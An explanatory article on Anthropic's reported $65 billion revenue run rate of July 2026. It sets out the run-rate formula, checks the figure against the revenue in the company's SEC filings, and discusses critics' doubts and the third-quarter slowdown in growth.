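# Anthropic's $65 billion revenue run rate of July 2026

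## What was reported in August 2026

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, analyze documents and write software. In August 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, it told investors that its revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A run rate is recent sales scaled up to a full year, and Anthropic had never taken in close to $65 billion over twelve months. News outlets reported the figure, citing unnamed people. Outsiders could begin to check it only in the autumn, when the company published its accounts in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

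### The company and its income

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 with a focus on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei, who led the group, is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president. The company, which sells no advertising, began commercial sales in 2023. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) put its revenue at $41 million that year and $386 million in 2024.

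Metered use, which Anthropic calls consumption revenue, made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the other 21%, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Businesses that build Claude into their products or use it on their own files pay by the token, a small unit of text. The profile lists the current price of the model Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A customer who sends it a million tokens of contracts and gets back a 100,000-token analysis pays $4 for the input and $2 for the output. Individual subscriptions cost $20 a month for the Pro plan, or $100 or $200 for plans with higher limits, and companies can buy seats for their staff.

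Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and changing software, brings in both subscription and usage-based revenue. A programmer gives it a task such as fixing a bug, and it reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and checks the result, making many separate calls to the model. Subscribers may pay for more use beyond their plan's limits. Spending can therefore grow as customers give it more work, even if the number of users stays the same. It can also fall quickly if customers who pay by usage use it less. A company with this kind of income has good reason to watch its sales over the last few weeks, which a run rate captures.

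### The reports of 15 and 17 August

Until the summer Anthropic had announced its run rates itself. A blog post of 29 May, *Anthropic's self-reported run-rate revenue growth is wild* (2026), collected the statements: $14 billion on 12 February, more than $30 billion on 6 April, and then, in the announcement of a $65 billion fundraising round, word that the run rate had crossed $47 billion earlier in May. (The size of that round and the run rate reported in August are the same number by coincidence. The first is money investors put in, the second a measure of sales.)

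On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, the first formal step towards a stock market listing. It did not give a price or a number of shares. The next financial figures came out through the press rather than in a company announcement. US law is a likely reason, since a company preparing an offering may sound out large investors in private but has little room to promote itself in public.

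The first report came on Saturday 15 August. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), a Bloomberg story, described documents Bloomberg had seen that Anthropic was using with prospective investors. According to the documents, revenue for April to June was more than $11.5 billion, up from $4.73 billion in the first quarter and more than fourteen times the $787 million of the second quarter of 2025. The company also told investors that its adjusted operating income for the quarter was positive, but Bloomberg's story gave no amount. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, and "adjusted" means that the company has left out some of those costs, mainly the shares it gives its staff as pay. The story described the revenue figure as preliminary and open to revision. A representative of Anthropic declined to comment.

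Bloomberg was the first to report the run rate, on Monday 17 August. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) followed later that day, citing one person "familiar with the matter" who said that Anthropic had shared the figure with investors as part of its ongoing financial updates. CNBC also cited unnamed sources and said Anthropic had given the update over the preceding weekend, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Hits $65 Billion Annualized Revenue Run Rate* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* took both the quarterly revenue and the run rate from Bloomberg. It added that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, whose latest run rate was $40 billion, but cautioned that the two companies may not measure revenue in the same way.

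Four news organizations published reports within three days, all describing what Anthropic had told its investors. Their agreement is good evidence that Anthropic gave out the figure but little evidence that the figure was right, because none of the reporters mentioned seeing the sales records behind it. The report on quarterly revenue is stronger than the one on the run rate, because it came from documents that journalists had read and covered a period that had already closed. Reuters heard about the run rate by word of mouth, and only as a threshold ("topped $65 billion"), with no exact value or explanation of the calculation.

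The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* was the most sceptical of the August articles. It noted that Anthropic had not published the number, and that a company about to sell shares has an interest in presenting its growth favourably. It recommended treating such figures as "directional rather than definitive", which was sound advice in August. The article did not doubt the growth itself, since $65 billion fitted the rise from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in the spring and $47 billion in May.

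Axios described the $65 billion as a sevenfold increase since the end of 2025, which is correct, since 65 divided by 9 is a little over 7. Benzinga's summary instead described a sevenfold increase "from a year earlier". That cannot be right if the run rate was climbing throughout 2025 and reached $9 billion only in December, because it would have been lower in July 2025, and growth over the following twelve months would have been well above sevenfold.

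### A run rate beside recognized revenue

Recognized revenue is the amount a company books for a past period under accounting rules, so a full-year figure includes the slow months. A run rate estimates a year's revenue from recent sales alone. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and adding a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12.

Run rate and recognized revenue can differ widely without either being wrong. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its recognized revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, as Rijo reported from the filing. Anthropic reached the $9 billion pace, or $750 million a month, only as the year ended. *An update on AI's most important number*, an article by You and Bye from the research group Epoch AI, puts the run rate at the start of the year at about $1 billion, or some $83 million a month.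 The midpoint of the two run rates is $5 billion, close to the recognized revenue.

When a company grows this fast, its run rate is much higher than its revenue for the past year. The two August reports differed for the same reason. The Next Web multiplied second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion by four to get a yearly pace of about $46 billion, nearly $20 billion below the run rate. Both figures can be correct if July sales were well above the April-to-June average, which The Next Web accepted "may well be true". But the $65 billion figure would then depend on the most recent and fastest growth, which no quarterly accounts yet covered.

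In the version of its prospectus filed on 10 November, Anthropic warned that run-rate revenue is not a forecast and does not replace revenue under standard accounting rules, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. News reports, by contrast, tend to explain a run rate as a prediction. Reuters called it a metric that "projects annual performance", and Axios called it an estimate of future annual revenue. Multiplying four weeks' revenue by thirteen gives a year's revenue only if sales stay level for the year, and Anthropic's sales had not stayed level for any length of time since it began selling. As a prediction for the next twelve months, the $65 billion reported in August could therefore have been too high or too low.

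### How the filings made a check possible

An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the US public. It includes a prospectus that describes the company's business, owners, accounts and risks to investors. The SEC's staff review the document, the company files amendments, and it cannot sell shares in the offering until the SEC declares the registration effective. The review is not an endorsement, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor passed judgment on whether the prospectus is accurate. The figures still come from the company, but it now states them publicly under its own name, whereas in August it had declined to comment.

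When the August reports appeared, the SEC had had a draft S-1 from Anthropic for more than two months, but the public could not read it because companies may submit a first draft in confidence. The first look at it came in late September, when Reuters reviewed the confidential prospectus and reported revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

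The S-1 closely matched Bloomberg's report of 15 August. Bloomberg had put second-quarter revenue at "more than $11.5 billion" and first-quarter revenue at $4.73 billion, and the S-1 gave $11.555 billion and $4.731 billion. Anthropic also made a second-quarter profit without the adjustments. Rijo gave operating income as $974 million with every operating cost included, in the only profitable quarter Anthropic had disclosed by then. On the adjusted basis, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company kept 19% of its revenue as operating profit, which works out at about $2.2 billion.

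The run rate can be checked against the first amendment, which gave revenue of $16.956 billion for July to September. Ehsan multiplied that by four to get a yearly pace of about $67.8 billion for the quarter. A run rate just above $65 billion at the end of July is at least roughly consistent with that pace.

The Next Web had expected the listing to produce audited figures, but the quarterly statements for 2026 in the filings are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Even in the prospectus, the run rate comes from internal data that no outside party has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Recognized revenue is therefore the more reliable measure, and the best outside check on any run rate Anthropic gives.

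The $65 billion figure is now out of date. In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic put its run rate at about $81 billion as of 31 October. It priced its shares on 18 November for trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT, and announced two days later that the offering had closed (Anthropic, 2026). As a listed company, it must now publish its accounts every quarter under US rules.

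## How Anthropic calculates its run rate

Anthropic's formula for its run rate had been in the press for months when the $65 billion figure came out. On 24 March Muppidi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Revenue Math Comes Into Focus*, a newsletter of the technology news site The Information, described it on the word of a person with direct knowledge of the company's finances. Anthropic adds 13 times the last four weeks of API revenue to 12 times a month of chatbot subscriptions. (The API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which customers' own software sends work to Claude.)

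Karen Kwok, a columnist at Reuters Breakingviews, published the same formula at the end of May, also from an unnamed source. Her version, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, uses the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by consumption. This category is slightly wider than the API, since subscribers can also buy metered use beyond their plan's limits.

Anthropic itself defined its run rate in the S-1 amendment of 10 November, and the definition, as Ehsan reported it, matches the Breakingviews definition in every element. The formula was the same in March, May and November, so Anthropic very probably used it for the July figure too.

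Subscribers pay by the month, so monthly subscription revenue is multiplied by 12. Metered use changes from day to day and probably drops at weekends, when most offices are closed. Calendar months vary in length and number of weekends, but every 28-day window has exactly four of each weekday, so consumption sales are easier to compare from one window to the next. Multiplying a window's sales by 13 covers 364 days, which leaves out one day of the year, or about 0.3% of consumption sales.

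Muppidi's source added that Anthropic bases the subscription part on the number of subscriptions active that day. Someone who takes out a $20-a-month plan on 31 July therefore adds $240 to that day's run rate. In its July accounts, Anthropic would normally record about 65 cents of the $20 as revenue, which is one day's share.

The formula also counts sales through cloud companies at the full price the end customer pays. Counting only what Anthropic keeps would lower its revenue by about 6–10%, according to a person familiar with its finances cited in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

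### A worked example

Suppose, purely as an assumption, that consumption made up 80% of the $65 billion and subscriptions the other 20%. That is close to Sacra's split for the first nine months of 2026, though the split in July may have been different. Working backwards through the formula gives these amounts:

| Type of sale | Recent sales | Multiplied by | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | $4.00 billion in 28 days | 13 | $52 billion |
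| Subscriptions | $1.083 billion in a month | 12 | $13 billion |
| Total | | | $65 billion |

On this assumption, customers used $4 billion worth of Claude in four weeks, or about $143 million a day. A different split between consumption and subscriptions would hardly change the monthly total, which would be about $5.4 billion whether all the revenue came from consumption ($5 billion every 28 days, adjusted to an average month) or from subscriptions ($65 billion divided by 12).

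Harrison Rolfes, a senior analyst at the investment research firm PitchBook, told Lauricella in *How Anthropic makes money* that the run rate meant about $5.4 billion a month, up from $3.9 billion in May, when the run rate was $47 billion. Of the $65 billion reported on 17 August, then, about $5.4 billion was one month's sales of AI services, and the other $59.6 billion was extrapolated from it.

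### What annualizing does to the figure

Anthropic's run rate at the end of July 2026 was more than three times its revenue for the twelve months to June, which was about $20 billion. According to its filed accounts, the company booked $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and less than $3.8 billion in the second half of 2025.

Because sales are rising so fast, the run rate also depends on the window used, and shorter, later windows give higher figures. In the 27 May column *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, Kwok added Anthropic's first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion to the $10.9 billion it expected in the second quarter, and doubled the sum to get a "conservative" yearly figure of about $31 billion. Multiplying the second quarter alone by four gives $43.6 billion. Anthropic's own figure that month, from a 28-day window, was $47 billion.

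The run rate can also understate revenue for the year ahead. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion and then booked more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so $9 billion would have been far too low as a forecast. Starting from July's sales of $5.4 billion, a run rate of $65 billion, the next twelve months would bring in about $90 billion if sales grew by 5% a month and about $47 billion if they shrank by 5% a month. According to Ehsan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how far a later run rate will fall short of the following year's revenue.

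A single unusual month also has an outsized effect. An extra $100 million of consumption in the 28-day window adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if the customer never spends the money again, but only $100 million to the revenue in the accounts. Willison found a possible case in May, when an AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to put usage limits on its employees' Claude licenses. He multiplied that by 12 and got an extra $6 billion of run rate. Anthropic's own multiplier of 13 for consumption would make it $6.5 billion, about 14% of the $47 billion that the company had just announced. The story is secondhand and the client anonymous, so it is no evidence that the $47 billion was inflated, but it illustrates how much one customer's mistake could change the figure.

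Ehsan reported that Anthropic acknowledged two other distortions in the prospectus. The first is that the run rate can swing with holiday usage. If consumption fell by half in one of the four weeks, as it might at Christmas, the consumption part would drop by an eighth, or $6.5 billion in the example above. The second is that the run rate can include amounts from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. This raises the figure, because Anthropic may cut those customers off, which would end their spending.

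Before it went public, Anthropic could also choose when to announce a run rate, so it could wait for four weeks of strong sales. Its announcements in February, April and May came at irregular intervals, two alongside funding rounds and one alongside a partnership. The choice of date probably made little difference in the first half of 2026, because sales were rising so fast that almost any date would have set a record, but it would matter more once growth slowed.

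### Run rate and annual recurring revenue

All of these effects would be smaller if customers had committed to keep spending, as many customers of traditional software companies have. Such companies report annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force. A firm with 1,000 customers, each on a twelve-month contract worth $12,000, has an ARR of $12 million. A customer who stops using the software in March still owes the fee until the contract ends, and the firm loses the income only if the customer doesn't renew. ARR doesn't guarantee future revenue, and accounting rules don't define it, but contracts back most of it.

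A customer that buys Claude by the token pays only for the tokens it uses, unless it has signed a separate commitment to spend. It can send less work to the model, switch to a cheaper one or move to a competitor, and Anthropic's sales fall the same day. Rolfes described the company's revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", and listed the share of usage under contract among what investors still needed to learn from the S-1. In the worked example, only the $13 billion from subscriptions resembles ARR, and even individual subscribers on monthly plans can cancel after any month.

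Kwok's column gave two early signs that customers might cut back. Uber's chief technology officer said that the company had used up its full-year AI budget by April, and The Verge reported that Microsoft was reducing its use of Claude Code because token costs were growing faster than budgets. Uber's case shows why annualizing such spending is risky. If a company spends a year's budget in four months, its annualized spending is three times what it had planned, and it has to find more money or stop spending. Anthropic's sales kept growing after May, so evidently enough customers found more money, or new customers made up for those who did not.

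Analysts and journalists nevertheless use the two terms interchangeably. Rolfes called the July number "the $65 billion ARR figure" in the same interview where he doubted that the revenue was contractual. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic a capital efficiency ratio of 0.37 "on an ARR basis", based on $126.8 billion of capital. Multiplying the ratio by the capital gives $46.9 billion, so the "ARR" must be the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced in May. The abbreviation adds to the confusion, since some people read ARR as "annualized run rate".

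Calling Anthropic's run rate "annual recurring revenue" is misleading. The run rate shows only that customers had recently been buying at a pace of $65 billion a year, but a reader who sees "$65 billion of annual recurring revenue" will reasonably assume that customers have signed up to pay about that much over the coming year. Investors usually pay more for a dollar of contracted income than for a dollar that depends on next month's usage, so the wrong label can make a company look more valuable than its figures justify.

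### The dispute over the company's figures

Some critics went further and doubted that Anthropic had made the sales at all. In early April, Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion, more than double the figure it had given in February. Martin Peers of The Information complained mildly that quoting monthly or annualized revenue was "getting old", and said that the sooner Anthropic and OpenAI went public and published proper accounts, the better. Ed Zitron, a writer known for attacking the economics of AI, did not believe the number.

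In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, published in May, Zitron (2026) compared Anthropic's announced run rates with its reported revenue. He divided each run rate by 12 and assigned the result to a month. The $14 billion run rate announced on 12 February gave $1.17 billion for January, the $19 billion announced on 3 March gave $1.58 billion for February, and the $30 billion announced on 6 April gave $2.5 billion for March. These add up to $5.25 billion, more than the $4.8 billion in first-quarter revenue that The Wall Street Journal had reported. Zitron acknowledged that the choice of periods might explain the difference.

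The 28 days before the February announcement ran from mid-January to 12 February, so they included nearly two weeks of February. The window for the $30 billion figure also reached into April. Because sales were rising so fast, assigning each figure to the previous calendar month probably makes every month's sales look too large.

Zitron's main argument rested on a court declaration of 9 March, in which Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said under oath that the company's revenue was "exceeding $5 billion to date". Rao was describing the harm Anthropic would suffer if the US government labeled it a supply chain risk, so Zitron argued that he had no reason to make the business look small. The Information had put revenue for 2025 alone at $4.5 billion, and the run rates implied about $2.75 billion more for January and February. Zitron concluded that Rao's figure and the announced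 run rates could not both be right. A blog post that took his side, flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed*, compared Anthropic to a lemonade stand that sells $10 worth in July and boasts of a "$120-a-year pace".

The accounts Anthropic filed in the autumn show combined revenue of $5.012 billion for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Rao's "exceeding $5 billion" matches that total almost exactly, so the declaration most likely covered only the years whose books had closed. If so, "to date" was a poor choice of words, because Anthropic had probably taken in over $2 billion more by 9 March. But the sworn statement would then be consistent with the run rates.

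Zitron also gave a second total, which he credited to flyingpenguin. It converted the run rates announced between January 2025 and 3 March 2026 into monthly revenue and came to about $6.66 billion. He offered it as further proof that the numbers did not add up. Subtracting the filed revenue for 2025 leaves about $2.1 billion for the first nine weeks of 2026. Anthropic booked $4.731 billion in the whole first quarter, presumably most of it towards the end, so $2.1 billion is if anything low.

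He also guessed that Anthropic might be counting prepayments as revenue immediately. If a large customer paid $50 million for a year's worth of tokens and Anthropic counted it all in the 28-day window, the payment would add $650 million to the run rate, thirteen times what the customer had agreed to spend. Zitron offered no evidence that this happened. The definition in the prospectus refers to consumption fees, which suggests that Anthropic counts tokens when customers use them.

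On 29 May, before any accounts were public, Willison wrote that sceptics were wrong to dismiss the numbers just because they came from Anthropic. He argued that the company had included them in announcements of its funding rounds, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. He thought Anthropic was even less likely to lie because the real numbers would come out when it filed for its stock market listing. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) made the same two points in his newsletter.

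Willison's reply was slightly wrong about where the figures appeared. The $14 billion and $47 billion were in funding announcements, but the $30 billion that Zitron disputed was in an announcement about a partnership with Google and Broadcom. The argument still mostly holds, because Anthropic closed a large funding round the following month and those investors would have seen any false figure. Fear of a lawsuit does not stop every fraud, however, and Willison's second point was stronger. A company that expects to publish its accounts within months has little to gain from inventing sales. When Anthropic published its accounts, its quarterly revenue was broadly in line with the run rates it had announced.

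The fraud argument covers invented sales, but it doesn't show whether a run rate represents the business fairly. Anthropic could accurately report its revenue for the last 28 days, multiply it by 13 as its definition prescribes, and still lead investors to overestimate what it would earn over the next year.

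## Growth from $1 billion to $81 billion, checked against quarterly revenue

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. The company never published a continuous series, so these figures come from funding announcements, press reports and, for the latest one, the prospectus. Walker (2026) gave a run rate of $1 billion for January 2025 in *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026*, a post for the share-registry company Carta. When Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, it put its August run rate at more than $5 billion. Willison quoted the company's statements for the next four dates.

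| Date | Run rate | Source | Average monthly growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1 billion | Walker | – |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | Anthropic's funding announcement | 24% |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic, quoted by Willison | 14% |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic, quoted by Willison | 37% |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | Anthropic, quoted by Willison | 55% |
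| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Anthropic, quoted by Willison | 42% |
| 31 July 2026 | over $65 billion | Axios, from Bloomberg | 14% |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | Ehsan, from the prospectus | 8% |

The last column gives the constant monthly growth rate that would take the run rate from one figure to the next. For example, the run rate went from $9 billion to $14 billion in 43 days, or about 1.4 months. Raising 14/9 to the power of 1/1.4 gives 1.37, or growth of 37% a month. Where a source gives only a month, the calculation uses the middle of that month, except for January 2025, where it uses the first day.

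These rates are approximate, partly because several of the figures are thresholds that Anthropic had passed by an unknown amount. The May figure is the least certain because Anthropic said on 28 May only that its run rate had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month". If it crossed on 1 May, the run rate had grown 73% a month since April and then grew 11% a month to the end of July. If it crossed on 27 May, the monthly rates were 31% and 16%. For any date in May, the monthly growth rate fell by roughly half or more.

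Growth was slower in late 2025 than earlier that year, surged between January and May 2026 and then fell back. The run rate would double in under seven weeks at the 55% monthly growth of February and March, but would take more than nine months to double at the 8% of August to October. Growth also slowed in dollar terms, from roughly $13 billion a month between early April and mid-May to $7 billion a month from then to the end of July, and $5 billion a month over the following three months.

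In February, Anthropic said that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Walker dated a $100 million run rate to January 2023, which would mean that it took two years instead of one to grow tenfold to $1 billion. That date is probably a year too early, because Anthropic booked only $41 million in all of 2023. Walker also asked whether the run rate would reach $150 billion in January 2027, which would be roughly another tenfold increase in a year. To get there from $81 billion at the end of October, it would have to grow by about 23% a month.

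### Sevenfold since when?

Outlook Business, like Axios, correctly measured the sevenfold rise from the end of 2025. International Business Times' *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026) mistakenly measured it "from a year earlier", as Benzinga did.

Fortune (2026) put the run rate at $4 billion in July 2025, which implies that it grew about sixteenfold in the year to July 2026. It grew thirteenfold from August 2025, when it was $5 billion.

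The quarterly accounts support the same conclusion. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly fifteen times that of the same quarter in 2025, and third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. International Business Times reported the second-quarter rise as "14-fold" in the same article as its sevenfold claim. It also gave Anthropic's "actual revenue" for 2025 as roughly $10 billion, more than twice the $4.585 billion in the filed accounts. The $10 billion figure is close to the run rate at the end of 2025, so the writer may have mistaken that rate for the year's total revenue.

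Both outlets that used the wrong base took the $65 billion figure from CNBC, but that does not prove CNBC made the mistake. The error understated Anthropic's growth over the year by more than half.

### The run rates beside the quarterly accounts

Anthropic's filings contain enough data to calculate revenue for every quarter since the start of 2025. Rijo reported $1.382 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and Sacra gave $2.545 billion for the first nine months. Subtracting the nine-month figure from the full year's $4.585 billion leaves $2.040 billion for the fourth quarter. Subtracting the third-quarter figure and the $787 million that Bloomberg found for the second quarter from the nine-month figure leaves $376 million for the first.

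| Quarter | Revenue | Change on previous quarter | Dollars added | Revenue times four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.376 billion | – | – | $1.5 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | +109% | $0.4 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | +76% | $0.6 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | +48% | $0.7 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | +132% | $2.7 billion | $18.9 billion |
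| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | +144% | $6.8 billion | $46.2 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | +47% | $5.4 billion | $67.8 billion |

When sales are rising, four times a quarter's revenue should be close to the run rate around or shortly after the middle of the quarter, and below the run rate at the quarter's end.

The announced figures fit that pattern. The $5.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025 is close to the "over $5 billion" that Anthropic gave for August, and the $8.2 billion for the fourth quarter is a little below the $9 billion at the end of December. The $18.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026 falls between the 12 February figure of $14 billion and the 6 April figure of $30 billion. The $46.2 billion for the second quarter is slightly below the May figure of $47 billion.

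A quarterly total can't confirm the run rate on a particular day, since different monthly patterns can produce the same total. But if Anthropic had inflated its run rates by a third or a half, quarterly revenue would have come out well below what those rates implied. Anthropic prepared both sets of figures, so their agreement shows that they are consistent but doesn't independently verify them.

The third quarter of 2026 was the first in which Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by fewer dollars than it had in the quarter before. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noticed this in *Anthropic, First Read*, a newsletter on AI industry finances, on 26 October, a week before Anthropic filed its third-quarter accounts. The original S-1 gave third-quarter revenue only as a multiple of revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024. From that multiple, 86, Cape Fear calculated third-quarter revenue of about $16.9 billion.

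Quarterly growth fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026, from 144% to 47%, but growth had been unusually fast in the first half of the year. The third-quarter rate was almost the same as the 48% of late 2025, on revenue more than eight times as large.

### Slow months, then a jump in October

Anthropic reports revenue by quarter, so any monthly figure is an estimate. The calculation below combines third-quarter revenue with the July run rate. It assumes that July's revenue was one-twelfth of $65 billion, that sales grew at a constant rate from July to September, and that the run rate and reported revenue cover the same sales.

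On these assumptions, Anthropic took in about $5.4 billion in July, which leaves $11.5 billion for August and September together. Steady growth of 4.3% a month would produce that total, with about $5.65 billion in August and $5.9 billion in September. If sales had kept growing 14% a month, as they did from May to July, the quarter would have brought in about $18.6 billion, $1.6 billion more than it did.

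September sales of $5.9 billion correspond to a run rate of about $71 billion, the same figure Ehsan calculated for 30 September. The run rate had therefore risen by about 9% in August and September combined, from $65 billion in July. It then rose by 14% in October, to the $81 billion Anthropic gave for 31 October.

Estimates of growth in August and September depend heavily on July's sales. Anthropic gave investors a preliminary third-quarter revenue figure of $16.8 billion on 14 October, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) relayed calculations by the financial blog ZeroHedge based on that figure. If July's sales were $5.4 billion, revenue grew about 3.4% a month in August and September. If the $65 billion run rate described only the pace on 31 July, sales for the whole month were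 lower, about $5.2 billion, and growth was 6.6% a month. With the final revenue figure of $16.956 billion, the two growth rates become about 4% and a little over 7%. Both are far below the 33% a month that ZeroHedge calculated for the first seven months of the year.

The former Wall Street analyst Henry Blodget (2026) drew the most pessimistic conclusion from the preliminary figures, estimating in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic "barely grew from July to September". He also cited a report by DealBook, The New York Times's business newsletter, that Anthropic had not given investors a run rate based on September at the October meeting. Blodget took this as a sign that the number would not have looked impressive beside July's.

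He was probably right about that, since a run rate of $71 billion would have been a modest increase from $65 billion after two months. But "flattened" was too strong, and the October figure counts against his suggestion that the company might be near a lasting slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on 28 October that growth was likely picking up again in the fourth quarter, and the $81 billion figure that Anthropic published two weeks later supported this.

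One month's jump in October does not mean that quarterly growth will recover. A run rate of $81 billion is about $6.75 billion a month. If sales stayed at that level, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, up 19% on the third. To match the third quarter's 47% growth, Anthropic would need nearly $25 billion, which would require sales to grow by about 21% a month in November and December.

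### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic has given an amount for only one cause of the slower growth, lower prices. Nolan quoted the amended prospectus as attributing "a decrease of approximately $600 million" between the second and third quarters to lower prices on new model versions and to contractual discounts. Without that decrease, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and growth would have been 52% instead of 47%, so lower prices explain only a small part of the drop from 144%. Their net effect was probably even smaller, because some customers use a model more when it becomes cheaper.

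Anthropic may have had to cut prices because its rivals had improved. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the company had been through "a rough patch" in the practical quality of its models compared with others. He wrote that people disliked three successive versions of Opus, Anthropic's model for complex work, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned data retention issues with Fable, a more expensive Anthropic model, which the S-1 discusses.

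Usage data give this explanation some support. Sacra reported that OpenAI was cutting prices aggressively to compete for developers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed in the week ending 18 August, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But this is weak evidence about revenue. OpenRouter cautions that token counts do not translate directly into spending, and a cheap model can process far more tokens than an expensive one for the same money.

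Both Blodget and Mowshowitz raised the possibility of a seasonal dip. August is a slow month in many offices, which would reduce metered use, and the rebound in October fits this explanation. But Blodget thought it was early in the product's life for such a strong seasonal effect, and would have expected growth to speed up again in September. The previous year does not support the theory either, since revenue grew faster in the third quarter of 2025 than in the fourth. One year is weak evidence, though, because growth from new customers could have hidden a summer dip.

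A fourth possibility is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted to buy. Blodget called this "a high-quality problem", because the demand would still be there once capacity caught up. Anthropic's purchases make a shortage plausible. According to Rijo, the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, although it cost significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. A company with plenty of spare capacity would have little reason to pay that premium. The purchases don't show how many sales Anthropic lost, if any.

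The US government also interrupted Anthropic's sales. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This is a poor explanation for the slow third quarter, because nearly all of the interruption fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Any sales lost in June would have lowered second-quarter revenue and made third-quarter growth look better. The withdrawal could have done lasting harm only if customers switched to other companies' models in June and did not come back, or became wary of depending on a supplier whose products the government might remove.

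Wallstreetcn argued that the cause was more lasting. It cited an index on which the price of Anthropic's tokens had fallen to a record low, and data from the corporate spending platform Ramp showing that companies were using more AI while their spending on it was flat at best. It attributed this to the growing market share of cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. Revenue falls if prices drop faster than use grows. That had not happened to Anthropic, whose revenue grew throughout the period, and October's 14% rise is hard to reconcile with customers no longer spending more.

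Stronger competition, seasonal weakness and a shortage of compute could all have contributed to the slowdown, and the published figures do not separate their effects. Growth was also bound to slow at some point. Another quarter of 144% growth would have brought quarterly revenue to $28 billion, an increase of more than $16 billion in three months. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, and that warning also applies to the period after October.

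### The claim of more than $100 billion

In September, a claim attributed to The New York Times put Anthropic's run rate above $100 billion. The accounts rule out sales that high at the time. A run rate of $100 billion requires about $8.3 billion of sales a month. If Anthropic had sold that much in September and $5.4 billion in July, only $3.2 billion of the quarter's revenue would remain for August. Sales would have had to fall by 41% in August and then more than double in September. Anthropic's own figure for the end of October was still only $81 billion.

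The number most likely began as a forecast. According to Wallstreetcn, the market had generally expected a run rate of more than $100 billion by the end of 2026. In August, Free Press Journal relayed a Financial Times report that investors expected the run rate to keep growing at a similar pace, "putting 2026 revenue in a range of $100 billion to $120 billion".

That wording mixes up revenue and run rate. Anthropic recognized $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so revenue of $100 billion for the year would require almost $67 billion in the fourth quarter, about four times the third quarter's revenue. The forecast makes sense only as a year-end run rate. A reader who missed that it was a forecast could easily have mistaken it for a current figure.

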